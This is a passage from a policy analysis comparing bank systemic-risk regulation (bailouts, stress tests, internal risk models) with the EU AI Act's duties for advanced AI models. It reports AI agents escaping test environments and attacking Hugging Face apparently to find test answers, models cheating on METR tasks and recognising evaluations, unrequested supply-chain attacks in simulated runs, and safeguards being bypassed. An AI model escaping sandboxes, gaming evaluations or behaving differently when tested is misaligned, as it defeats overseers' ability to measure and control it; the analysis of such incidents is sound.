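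In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht doubted that OpenAI mainly wanted a bailout. He argued that the company gains from merely seeming too big to fail, because investors feel safer and politicians hesitate to withdraw their support for AI. The expectation of a rescue similarly lowers banks' costs for years before anyone finds out whether the rescue would happen.

Leicht gave three reasons why a rescue was unlikely. OpenAI employs few people compared with the carmakers that the US government saved in 2008 and 2009. Other firms could use its data centres and engineers, and much of the planned spending had not happened yet. And AI was unpopular with voters. But he doubted that OpenAI could collapse without dragging down the rest of the industry, which weakens Sacks's argument that competitors would take over.

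A bank facing a run cannot survive weeks in a bankruptcy court. An AI company's customers pay for a service and have no deposits to withdraw, so the company could keep its servers running under court protection while its creditors negotiated. It would still need cash for electricity and staff, and could struggle to raise it if it was losing money on every customer.

The way companies pay for the boom is probably a greater danger to the financial system. Suppose a chipmaker invests 10 in a data-centre company, which borrows another 20 and spends all 30 on chips. The chipmaker records sales of 30, but a third of that is its own money. If too few customers rent the chips, the chipmaker loses its investment and future sales, and the lenders lose money too. Horowitz's opinion column *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* attributes to the International Monetary Fund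 (IMF) a count of 14 such transactions since 2023, with about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt.

Financial authorities have been warning about AI share prices since at least October 2025, when the Bank of England said the valuations of AI companies looked stretched. The IMF noted the same month that prices can fall abruptly after technology booms, and Cecchetti and colleagues added their own warning in December. In April 2026 the IMF judged that the effect of a sharp slowdown in AI investment on financial stability "appears modest currently". These warnings are mostly about investors losing money. A crash in AI shares would meet the 2009 definition of systemic risk only if it also disrupted financial services, perhaps because banks had lent heavily to data-centre companies.

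The argument became less hypothetical in November 2026. A sell-off in AI shares pulled the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, down 3.7 percent on 20 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he’ll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had resigned the week before over a personal scandal. Trump pressed the board to reinstate him, and when it did, Nvidia's market value rose by nearly a trillion dollars in a day. *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026), from the left-wing outlet Common Dreams, quoted the former labour secretary Robert Reich as saying that Nvidia had officially become too big to fail.

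Nvidia was not insolvent, and the government did not repay Nvidia's lenders. Bank rescues usually protect creditors while shareholders lose most of their money, but this intervention mainly benefited shareholders. Still, it makes Sacks's promise of a year earlier harder to rely on. A government that says it will never rescue a company can change its mind when the alternative is a crash. In 2008, the US authorities rescued AIG a day after Lehman went bankrupt. Progressive Democrats in the House have drafted a resolution against AI bailouts, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*, but a resolution would be no easier to keep to in a crisis than Sacks's promise.

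### When a model disappears

Firms can lose a model they depend on even if its provider is financially sound. The provider might retire it, a technical fault might take it offline, or a regulator might order it off the market. As with a bank's services, the damage depends on how easily users can find a substitute.

Having five leading developers helps less than Sacks's argument suggests. Suppose a bank uses a model to screen 10,000 payments a day for fraud, and its staff can check 500 by hand. If that model becomes unavailable, a rival can supply another the same day, but the bank needs six weeks to test it. Until then the bank must delay most payments or let them through unchecked. The time users need to switch therefore matters as much as the number of alternatives. Whatever their cause, the outages that disrupted air travel, email and bank transactions in the United States in November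 2026 show how much can depend on a few shared services.

The EU already has rules for this problem in finance. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to have a plan for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function. European financial authorities can also designate a supplier as critical, based on how badly its failure would affect financial stability, how important the institutions that rely on it are, and how hard it would be to replace. They can then inspect the supplier and recommend changes. As a last resort, national supervisors can make banks stop using it.

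The first list, from November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank that uses a model through one of those clouds therefore has a supervised supplier, but the company that trained the model may have no financial supervisor. Cecchetti and colleagues warned that if an AI system running an energy grid or a telecoms network failed, it could cut off digital payments and quickly cause a financial crisis. The Act does not require a grid operator to plan for the loss of its model.

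These rules come closest to addressing the part of the too-big-to-fail problem caused by customers' dependence. They are based on what customers would lose if a service failed, whereas the AI Act focuses mainly on how capable a model is. Regulators could extend this approach to hospitals and power companies without deciding whether a model is dangerous or its provider deserves rescuing.

### When a model does harm and its maker prospers

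A model that helps someone build a weapon has failed in the sense most important under the AI Act, even though its provider may be profitable and its other customers may notice nothing. The banking concept does not cover this case, because there is no insolvent company to rescue and lending the provider money would not help the victims.

Moral hazard can still arise here, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose a company worth 100 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs 1,000 billion, and a safety measure costing 1 billion would halve that chance. The measure would save society 5 billion on average but the company only 0.5 billion, because the company cannot lose more than 100 billion. If it cared only about money, it would not buy the measure. The shareholders of the bank that bet 12 of other people's money were in the same position.

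Compulsory insurance would be a natural counterpart to bank capital. If the company had to carry cover for 300 billion, the safety measure would reduce the insurer's expected payments by 1.5 billion a year. An insurer that could verify the improvement might lower the premium by about as much, which would cover the cost of the measure. Cecchetti and colleagues propose, more broadly, "skin-in-the-game" requirements under which AI providers and users bear an appropriate share of the risk.

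Bank capital can absorb a loss even when nobody understands what caused it, but an insurer has to price the risk beforehand. Insurers have decades of data on house fires and none on AI catastrophes. Common exposure makes pricing harder still. Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a claim for 10. If their failures are independent, the chance that the insurer owes more than 50 in a given year is less than 1 in 1,000. If all the firms use the same model and fail together, it has a 1 percent chance each year of owing 1,000.

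Nuclear power shows what governments do when the possible damage exceeds what insurers can cover. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, explain that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American operators' liability for radiological damage at the most insurance the industry can obtain. Victims can be paid quickly up to that amount, but the cap does not make a larger accident less likely. The operator is not liable for damage above the cap, just as the AI company can lose only 100 billion. Kierans and colleagues also note that operators with inadequate security can be liable for harm caused by outsiders. They think AI companies should likewise remain responsible when others misuse their systems.

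PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is not looking for government rescue* quotes Altman as saying, in an interview recorded in October 2025, that when something gets big enough, the federal government is "kind of the insurer of the last resort". That is probably true of a catastrophe, since no private company could compensate millions of victims. Such protection is also free insurance for AI companies, which a government could charge for or offset with stricter safety rules.

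Policy has been moving away from stronger liability. The EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. In November 2026 officials on Trump's AI task force urged American agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, hoping that companies would report serious incidents more readily, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News. Supervisors could be better informed as a result, but companies would also have less to lose from an incident.

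### Winding up a model

Resolution, the orderly handling of a failed bank, has a more practical counterpart for AI companies. A plan for a bankrupt AI company could name another firm to run its models, or give a trusted custodian a copy of each model's weights (its trained parameters). The new operator would also need enough computing capacity, and preferably some of the engineers who knew the model's faults. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so a resolution plan would have to cover what happens to them after that.

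Convertible debt could help here too. If lenders agreed in advance to become shareholders when an AI company ran short of money, the company could shed debt without a long dispute and keep serving its customers. The change of ownership would not make a dangerous model any safer.

Bank resolution aims to keep essential services going, but a dangerous model may have to be stopped at once. A regulator would need one plan for keeping a model running and another for shutting it down, and might need both at once if hospitals depended on a model that turned out to help attackers. Having a custodian keep a spare copy also gives thieves another target, so it could be reasonable for a harmless model but too risky for a powerful one.

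A provider can shut down a model for everyone only while it controls the weights, as it does when people use the model through its servers. Once the provider has published the weights, anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own computers without contacting the provider. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The AI Act lets the Commission order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, and the provider can then delete its own copy and ask websites to remove theirs. But the provider cannot find every private copy, let alone the versions that users have altered and renamed.

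A bank's deposits and loans are legal claims, which an authority can transfer or cancel, but a model's weights are a file that works regardless of who legally owns it. If the weights are to be published, nearly any measure in a resolution plan to limit harm therefore has to be taken before release. Publication also makes the model much easier to keep available if its developer goes bankrupt, because users already have copies.

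### Whether designation is a privilege

Putting a bank on an official list of systemically important institutions could worsen the too-big-to-fail problem by showing lenders which banks the government would rescue. There is some evidence that banks value being expected to get a rescue. Brewer and Jagtiani found that American banks paid at least $15 billion extra in eight mergers that took them past the size commonly considered too big to fail.

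Those mergers took place before official designation came with heavy duties. When the US authorities later designated some companies other than banks, the insurer MetLife challenged its designation in court and won in 2016. General Electric lost its designation the same year after selling much of its finance business. Both companies' efforts suggest that designation was a burden to them. Probably, then, banks benefit from being important, and regulators use designation to impose duties in return.

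The AI Act offers providers even less in return. A provider in the systemic-risk class gets no emergency loans, no state guarantee and no limit on its liability. It might gain some prestige, or an advantage over smaller competitors that find the duties harder to afford, but there is little sign that designation has made it cheaper for any AI company to borrow. The favours that critics complain about do not come from designation. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer's *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* describes looser regulation and protection from liability as a "covert" bailout of the AI industry. American politicians did not need an official list to grant or propose these favours. They did so because they consider AI important to the economy and to competition with China.

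That could change if lawmakers attached benefits to official status. Kierans and colleagues suggest a federal certificate for AI developers that document their safety practices well, and that liability caps like the nuclear industry's could encourage developers to take part. A cap might persuade companies to reveal more about their models. But it would be worth most to the companies that could do the most damage, so the authorities would have to be confident that certified developers really were safer.

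## Stress tests, model evaluations and firms' own risk estimates

A government that wants to treat safer firms more favourably has to identify them. Bank supervisors rely partly on stress tests, which calculate what a bank's capital would be after a specified severe scenario, such as a deep recession. The AI Act also requires providers to test the most advanced models, but the providers choose most of the tests and decide what result is acceptable.

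### How a bank stress test works

The supervisor starts by writing a scenario, for example that over the next three years unemployment rises to 10 percent, house prices fall by a third and share prices halve. All the banks get the same scenario, so no bank can choose an easy one, and investors can compare the results.

A loss model then estimates how much each bank would lose in the scenario. Suppose 1 percent of a bank's mortgage borrowers default in a normal year. Based on past recessions, the model might predict that 6 percent would default in the scenario, and that the bank would recover 70 percent of what they owe. The bank would then lose 1.8 percent of the total owed on its mortgages. The supervisor adds up the losses on all the bank's assets and subtracts the income the bank would still earn.

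The result is a capital ratio, which is capital divided by risk-weighted assets. Riskier assets get higher weights, so a government bond may count for nothing while an ordinary company loan counts in full. Suppose a bank has capital of 12 and risk-weighted assets of 100, which gives a ratio of 12 percent. In the scenario it loses 5, leaving capital of 7. Its surviving borrowers also become more likely to default, so their loans get higher weights and risk-weighted assets rise to 110. The ratio is now 7/110, or 6.4 percent. The international minimum for the best-quality capital is 4.5 percent, so the bank passes.

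If the bank had lost 8, its capital would have dropped to 4 and its ratio to 3.6 percent. It would have needed capital of 4.95 to meet the minimum, so it would have been 0.95 short. The supervisor could then have told the bank to raise that amount from shareholders.

In the United States, the further a bank's ratio falls in the scenario, the more capital it must hold in normal times, even if it passes. Our bank's ratio fell by 5.6 percentage points, so it would have to keep a ratio of about 10.1 percent (4.5 plus 5.6), ignoring dividends and any surcharge for systemic importance. If it dropped below that, it would have to limit dividends and bonuses. The EU's recent tests have had no formal pass mark, but supervisors consider the results when they decide how much capital each bank needs.

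### What stress tests have caught and missed

American supervisors tested the country's 19 largest banks in early 2009, when investors could not tell which of them were solvent. They estimated that the banks could lose about $600 billion over two years in an adverse scenario, and that ten of them needed a combined $75 billion or so in additional capital. They published the results for each bank. Nearly all of the ten then raised the money privately, which suggests that investors believed the results. But the Treasury had promised to supply any capital that investors would not, so it is hard to say how much of the recovery in confidence was due to the test.

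The latest EU-wide stress test, in 2025, covered 64 banks with about three-quarters of the EU's banking assets. In its adverse scenario, the banks lost €547 billion, and their combined capital ratio fell by 3.7 percentage points to about 12 percent.

Dexia, a Belgian-French bank, is the best-known example of a bank that passed a stress test and then failed. In the EU's test of July 2011, its capital ratio in the adverse scenario was 10.4 percent, more than twice the pass mark of 5 percent. By October, the governments of Belgium, France and Luxembourg were breaking it up and guaranteeing its borrowing. Dexia had funded long-term loans with short-term borrowing, which its lenders stopped renewing. The test measured potential losses, but Dexia's immediate problem was a lack of cash. The scenario also left out a default by the Greek government, which investors were already expecting.

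A stress test can only reveal a weakness that its scenario affects. Rising interest rates did much of the damage to Silicon Valley Bank, but the Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 assumed very low rates. (The bank was not yet due for a test in any case.) The EU's tests assume that each bank keeps the same mix of assets throughout the scenario. This makes the results easier to compare but leaves out the forced sales through which banks harm one another.

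Supervisors also have to decide how much to tell banks about the test. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its loss models and inviting comments on its scenarios. Banks had complained that they could not challenge the results without seeing the models. But a bank that knows the model can buy assets whose risk it underestimates. AI evaluators have the same problem, because a provider that knows the questions can train its model to answer them.

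### What AI providers have to test

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models classified as having systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something harmful.

The Code of Practice turns these duties into a procedure. The provider first works out how its model could cause each of the four specified risks, and any others that it identifies. It then tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. To interpret the results, it defines risk tiers, mainly according to what a model can do. For biological weapons, a provider might use three:

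- the model offers little more than a search engine does
- it saves a trained biologist a lot of time
- it enables someone without training to make a dangerous pathogen

The provider also writes acceptance criteria, which state what safeguards would make the risk in each tier acceptable. It leaves a safety margin for errors in its tests. If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. It explains its reasoning in a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers.

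The Code also normally requires independent outside evaluators. Providers can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described outside testing as an obligation under the AI Act in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But Article 55 does not say who must do the testing, so a provider that has not signed the Code could argue that its own staff are enough.

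| | Bank stress test | Tests of the most advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scenario | The supervisor, for all banks at once | The provider, for each risk it identifies |
| Who runs the test | The supervisor in the US; in the EU, the banks, using a common method that supervisors check | The provider, normally with outside evaluators |
| What it measures | Capital left after losses | What the model can do and how well its safeguards work |
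| What counts as failing | In the US, a capital ratio below a fixed minimum | A risk that does not meet the provider's own criteria |
| What follows | More capital, or limits on dividends | More safeguards, restricted use, or no release |

### Why AI has no equivalent of capital

A supervisor can subtract a bank's losses from its capital because both are amounts of money. An AI provider relies mainly on safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and filtering its output. Suppose tests show that a model answers 70 percent of difficult virology questions correctly and that its filter blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests. Nobody knows how to calculate the remaining harm from those two figures.

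Even the 99 percent figure is hard to interpret. If an attacker makes 100 attempts and each has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A real attacker would also learn from the failures. The filter might still be very useful if the provider notices repeated attempts and closes the account, so its value depends on things a one-off test does not measure.

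Capital can also absorb losses that the stress-test scenario left out, but a filter for biology questions does not stop a model from attacking computer networks. An AI provider therefore depends much more than a bank does on anticipating the right danger.

A failed model evaluation is also harder to remedy than a failed stress test. A bank with a shortfall of 0.95 can issue shares worth 0.95, but a provider whose model scores 10 points above its limit on a virology test cannot calculate how much extra filtering would offset the excess. The provider can add safeguards and test again, but the new result will still depend on how hard the testers tried to get around them.

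### How well AI tests measure

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026, METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR got the lowest figure by counting these attempts as failures and the highest by counting them as successes. If a provider had set the boundary between two risk tiers at 40 hours, the model's tier would have depended only on the scoring rule.

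Counting a cheating attempt as a success overstates the model's skill, because the model has not shown that it can do the task. But cheating can itself require skill, and a model that cheats may have been able to solve the task honestly. METR did not consider the figures robust.

Models can also recognize when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues studied this in 2025 with 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from ordinary use. Given a random pair with one of each, the best model would have rated the evaluation as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. If a model behaved better when it recognized a test, its provider would underestimate the risk, though these results do not show that the models did so. Newer models may be better at recognizing tests.

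Banks have also tried to look safer just before being measured. Lehman Brothers moved about $50 billion off its balance sheet shortly before the end of a quarter in 2008 to make its debts look smaller. Investigators later traced the transactions in its records, but it is much harder to establish why a model behaved well in a test. Under the Code, providers should minimize the chance that a model deceives its testers, but there is no agreed way to confirm that they have succeeded.

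The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provides some of the best outside evidence. By December 2025 it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested. The time its experts needed to find a general method for getting past safeguards on biological requests rose from about 10 minutes for one model to more than 7 hours for another released six months later. This is progress, and hours of expert work are easier to interpret than a benchmark score. But an attacker may have more than 7 hours, and anyone can use the method once somebody publishes it.

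The Institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the company's cybersecurity filters switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model carried out an unrequested attack through a software supplier on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the runs were simulated and lacked the usual filters, these figures do not show how often the released model would do this. They are more informative as a comparison between the models, much as investors can learn more from a common stress scenario about which of two banks is weaker than about either bank's chance of failing.

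A small sample can miss harmful answers even when a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If testers make 300 attempts and see no harmful answers, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, because a model with that rate would give none in 300 attempts about one time in 20 (0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.05). At a million similar requests a day, a 1 percent rate means 10,000 harmful answers a day.

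AI evaluations can also cause harm themselves. A bank stress test calculates the effects of a hypothetical recession, but an AI evaluation runs the actual model. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, OpenAI's agents escaped their closed test environment through an unknown flaw in software that connected it to the outside before they attacked Hugging Face. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test, although METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had entered other organizations' systems. A mistake in the set-up had left those models with internet access.

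### When banks estimate their own risks

Bank supervisors have also relied on firms' own judgement, especially in setting the risk weights. Under the first Basel rules, of 1988, a bank needed capital equal to 8% of what it lent to almost any company. A loan to a struggling airline required no more capital than a loan to a stable electricity company but earned more interest, so the rules rewarded banks for choosing the riskier borrower.

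The Basel Committee's second set of rules, published in 2004, let banks use internal models, once supervisors had approved them, to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. This was reasonable because a bank knows its borrowers better than a supervisor does, and banks with good data could distinguish riskier borrowers from safer ones. The Committee also hoped that banks would improve their risk management in order to qualify.

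A bank can profit from underestimating its risks, however. Suppose its model halves the risk weight on a loan of 100. The capital it needs for the loan drops from 8 to 4, and it can use the other 4 to support more lending.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, studies German banks that moved their loans to internal models in stages. Because each bank had some loans under its own model and others under the standard rules, the researchers could compare the two kinds of loan within the same bank. In an early version, they found that the models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans under the models defaulted more often than loans under the standard rules, yet banks had to hold less capital against them.

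The banks also charged higher interest on those loans. They seem to have known about the extra risk and included it in the price, while giving their supervisors a lower estimate. An honest error in the models would not easily explain this. The researchers also found that banks underreported risk more when they had more to gain from doing so.

Banks' internal models can produce different results even when no bank is trying to hold less capital. In 2013 the Basel Committee had 32 large banks assess the same hypothetical loans. Their answers suggested that two banks with identical assets could report capital ratios of 8 and 12 percent when the benchmark was 10 percent, though most banks were closer together.

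In 2017 the Basel Committee limited how much banks could lower their capital requirements by using their own risk models. Once the limit is fully in force, a bank's risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5 percent of the total under the standard rules. If the standard total is 100 and the bank's model gives 50, the bank must use 72.5. With a capital requirement of 8 percent, it needs 5.8 in capital instead of 4. Banks can still benefit from better information, but a very optimistic model no longer helps them much.

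AI providers have a similar incentive to underestimate risk, since a lower risk tier can mean an earlier release and cheaper safeguards. Their underestimates are also harder to detect. If a bank predicts that 1 percent of 10,000 borrowers will default and 200 do, its estimate was probably wrong. If a provider puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year, many years without one would be almost no evidence against a true figure of 1 in 1,000. The AI Office can check estimates of more common events, such as how often users get around a safeguard.

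It could borrow the other remedies too. Several teams could assess the same model independently, as the 32 banks did with the imaginary loans. A minimum set of safeguards for every model in the class would work like the 72.5 percent limit, because a provider could not remove them by estimating a low risk. The AI Office could also look for the equivalent of the German interest rates. If a company reports that a model is safe while its security staff restrict employees' access to it, the AI Office should ask why.

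### Who decides what counts as an acceptable risk

Regulators write the formula that turns banks' own risk estimates into a capital requirement, whereas under the Code an AI provider both estimates the risk and proposes the limit. Carey objected that the Act effectively lets the companies that create systemic risk define it. He argued that the Act's benchmarks and thresholds establish that a provider has duties but don't specify which dangers to look for or how to reduce them.

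He expected providers to favour risks that they could measure technically. A company can count how often a model completes a cyberattack, but it has no comparable test for damage to democracy. He saw signs of this in a draft of the Code, which asked providers to consider fundamental rights but did not require them to assess risks to those rights. He also worried about the drafting process, because the more than a thousand participants included the companies whose models the Code would cover, as well as civil society groups and academics.

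Carey acknowledged that providers have the expertise and that regulators often let firms manage their own risks, but he thought this was more unusual when the possible harm was this severe and wide-ranging.

Palumbo (2025), in *Delegated Powers, Political Choices*, argued that the Digital Services Act and the AI Act leave companies and the Commission to interpret vague aims such as public security, and so to make choices similar to those that EU constitutional law reserves for the legislature. The Court of Justice has held since its *Meroni* judgment of 1958 that lawmakers can delegate clearly defined powers but not wide discretion to make political choices. Such choices include settling controversial conflicts between interests and deciding when to restrict fundamental rights seriously. In one case, the Court held that only the legislature could decide what powers border guards should have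 over people they intercept at sea.

Close supervision would not solve this problem, because in Palumbo's view the Commission should not make political choices either. He warned that without objective criteria, decisions could become arbitrary, and that the public would find it harder to hold anyone accountable when a company carries out public policy.

Palumbo cites a 2014 case in which Britain challenged the power of the EU's securities regulator to ban short selling (betting that a price will fall). The Court upheld the power because the law set precise conditions for using it and courts could review its use. This suggests that delegation is easier to defend legally when the law specifies what to measure. Harm to "society as a whole" lacks the definite meaning that a bank's estimate of defaults has.

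His argument seems stronger for online platforms than for AI models. A platform that removes legal posts to reduce a systemic risk restricts its users' speech. A provider that stops its model from explaining how to make nerve gas is mostly controlling its own product, and few people would call that a controversial political choice. Harmful manipulation is a harder case because the provider has to distinguish it from persuasion.

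Defenders of the Act can reply that only the providers have the necessary knowledge. They know how they trained the model and what went wrong during testing, and a fixed list of tests in the law would soon be out of date. This is a good argument for letting providers design and run many of the tests, but a much weaker one for letting them choose the acceptable level of risk. Knowing how a model works does not determine how much danger the public should bear. Banks also knew their borrowers best, and the German evidence shows that some of them still reported risk estimates that were too low.

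Writing a numerical limit into law would also be difficult. Teichmann notes in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses require providers to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, but give no number for harms such as bias. He expects regulators and standards bodies to work out the acceptable levels over time. Bank regulators have similarly revised their capital rules several times since 1988.

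Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that providers decide what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, but do not have to present these as decisions. She proposes a public classification that would make such choices visible without dictating them. A company could still choose a lax limit, but the AI Office could more easily notice that the company's competitors had chosen stricter ones.

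### Which measures experts favour

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked 76 experts about 27 measures that providers could take. The experts judged how well each measure would reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The table shows the lowest and highest levels of agreement across those risks for some of the most popular measures.

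| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91 percent |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86 percent |
| Independent audits before release | 62–87 percent |
| Outside review of how a company tests its models | 63–83 percent |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75 percent |
| Limits set by a third party that halt development or release | 51–78 percent |

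The last measure is the closest to a bank's pass mark. Most experts supported it for every risk, but support was less consistent than for incident reporting or risk assessment, which the AI Act already requires. At least 91 percent of the experts considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. This is consistent with the measurement problems that METR and others have found, because running an audit is easier than getting a reliable answer from it.

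The survey is better evidence of what experts believe than of which measures work. Uuk and Brouwer's team told the experts to assume that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well and a competent regulator would oversee it. Bank supervision has often fallen short of that. Only about 8 percent of the participants worked in industry, while 40 percent came from non-profits. The researchers had also chosen many of the measures because experts already recommended them, which makes high agreement less surprising.

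### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can demand documents, test models itself, order a provider to correct a problem, and restrict a model or take it off the market. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

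The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some covered security, outside evaluations and how providers monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, which is mainly a copyright matter. Mätzler reports that providers of models classed as systemic-risk also had to answer questions about Article 55.

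These requests leave the AI Office dependent on what companies tell it, although a company risks a fine if its answers are wrong or misleading. The Commission therefore wants to do some of the testing itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was building secure environments for testing the most advanced models and was discussing this with OpenAI and Anthropic. This would bring AI supervision closer to the American stress test, in which the supervisor runs its own calculation. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has gone further by proposing to place EU safety teams inside the leading companies. American supervisors already keep permanent teams for the largest banks.

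The summer's incidents exposed large gaps in the Commission's information. In early November, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. Virkkunen told ECO and other journalists that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had sometimes learned of cases from the press. She said the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. A bank with such poor records of its own loans would fail any serious inspection. A company cannot report information it doesn't have, even when the rules require it to report incidents.

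In its new questions, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. Uuk describes an open letter from several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and a number of researchers. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about matters such as training compute and evaluation results, since the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

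In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources saying the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Any case would raise the question of whether the Act applies. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reported that experts therefore doubted whether the Act covered the summer's incidents, while a Commission official argued that it could apply if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the companies successfully argued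 that the Act did not apply, the AI Office might have little power over a dangerous model until its release, although the Code expects providers to have assessed the model's risks by then.

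## Systemic risk in international AI texts, and the Financial Stability Board as a model

The Commission can keep a dangerous model off the EU market, but it cannot stop a company in California or Hangzhou from releasing the model elsewhere, and the harm could still reach Europe. Governments could cooperate on such dangers more easily if they meant the same thing by "systemic risk". Most major international agreements on AI don't use the phrase, and those who use it disagree about what it covers.

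### An undefined phrase in the G7's code

On 30 October 2023 the G7 adopted a voluntary list of 11 actions for developers, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Under the first action, developers look for dangers such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, discrimination and disinformation. They also commit to reducing these risks, "in particular systemic risks". The code uses this phrase only once and does not define it, so a company cannot tell which of the dangers it covers.

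The last danger on the list is an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting an entire city, community or field of activity. Recital 110 of the AI Act contains the same item in nearly the same words, along with the items on self-copying models and critical infrastructure. The code is evidently one of the recital's international sources.

The G7 code also predates by three weeks the Commission's compromise text of 19 November 2023, which may have brought "systemic risk" into the negotiations on the Act. The Commission took part in the G7 talks, so its officials could have carried the phrase from the code into the Act. But they had been applying the Digital Services Act to the largest platforms since August, so they may have put the phrase into the code themselves. The overlap shows that the code and the Act are closely connected, but it doesn't establish where the phrase began.

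### Agreements that do without it

Two days after the G7 adopted its code, governments met at Bletchley Park in Britain for the first summit on AI safety. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including China, and the EU warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They were most concerned about general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced ones. This is almost exactly how the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities, though the declaration does not call the danger systemic.

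At the next summit, in Seoul the following May, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a joint statement, but China did not. The statement, on the Australian government's page *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), refers to "severe risks". Its two examples are a model that helps non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons and one that evades human oversight, perhaps by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Both resemble dangers that the EU's Code of Practice calls systemic. The ministers also planned to identify the level at which a risk would become severe without safeguards.

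The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, focused instead on risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) binds the states that ratify it. The convention excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to AI that protects their national security. It does not use the phrase "systemic risk", although the negotiators must have known the phrase, because the Council of Europe's (2024) report explaining the convention lists both the AI Act and the Hiroshima code among the documents they took into account.

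The same report explains that the convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI. An election distorted by false claims therefore falls within its scope whether or not any company loses money. Hacker and colleagues want the EU to drop the market condition from the AI Act's definition because they think rights and democracy should not be reduced to market effects. The Council of Europe could leave the condition out more easily because its powers do not depend on an internal market.

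### Two reports that reverse the EU's categories

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses "systemic risk" in nearly the opposite sense to the EU's. Ninety-six experts wrote it, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI by how the harm comes about. It classes weapons and cyberattacks as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction. Systemic risks come from widespread deployment and go beyond what the capabilities of individual models directly cause. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

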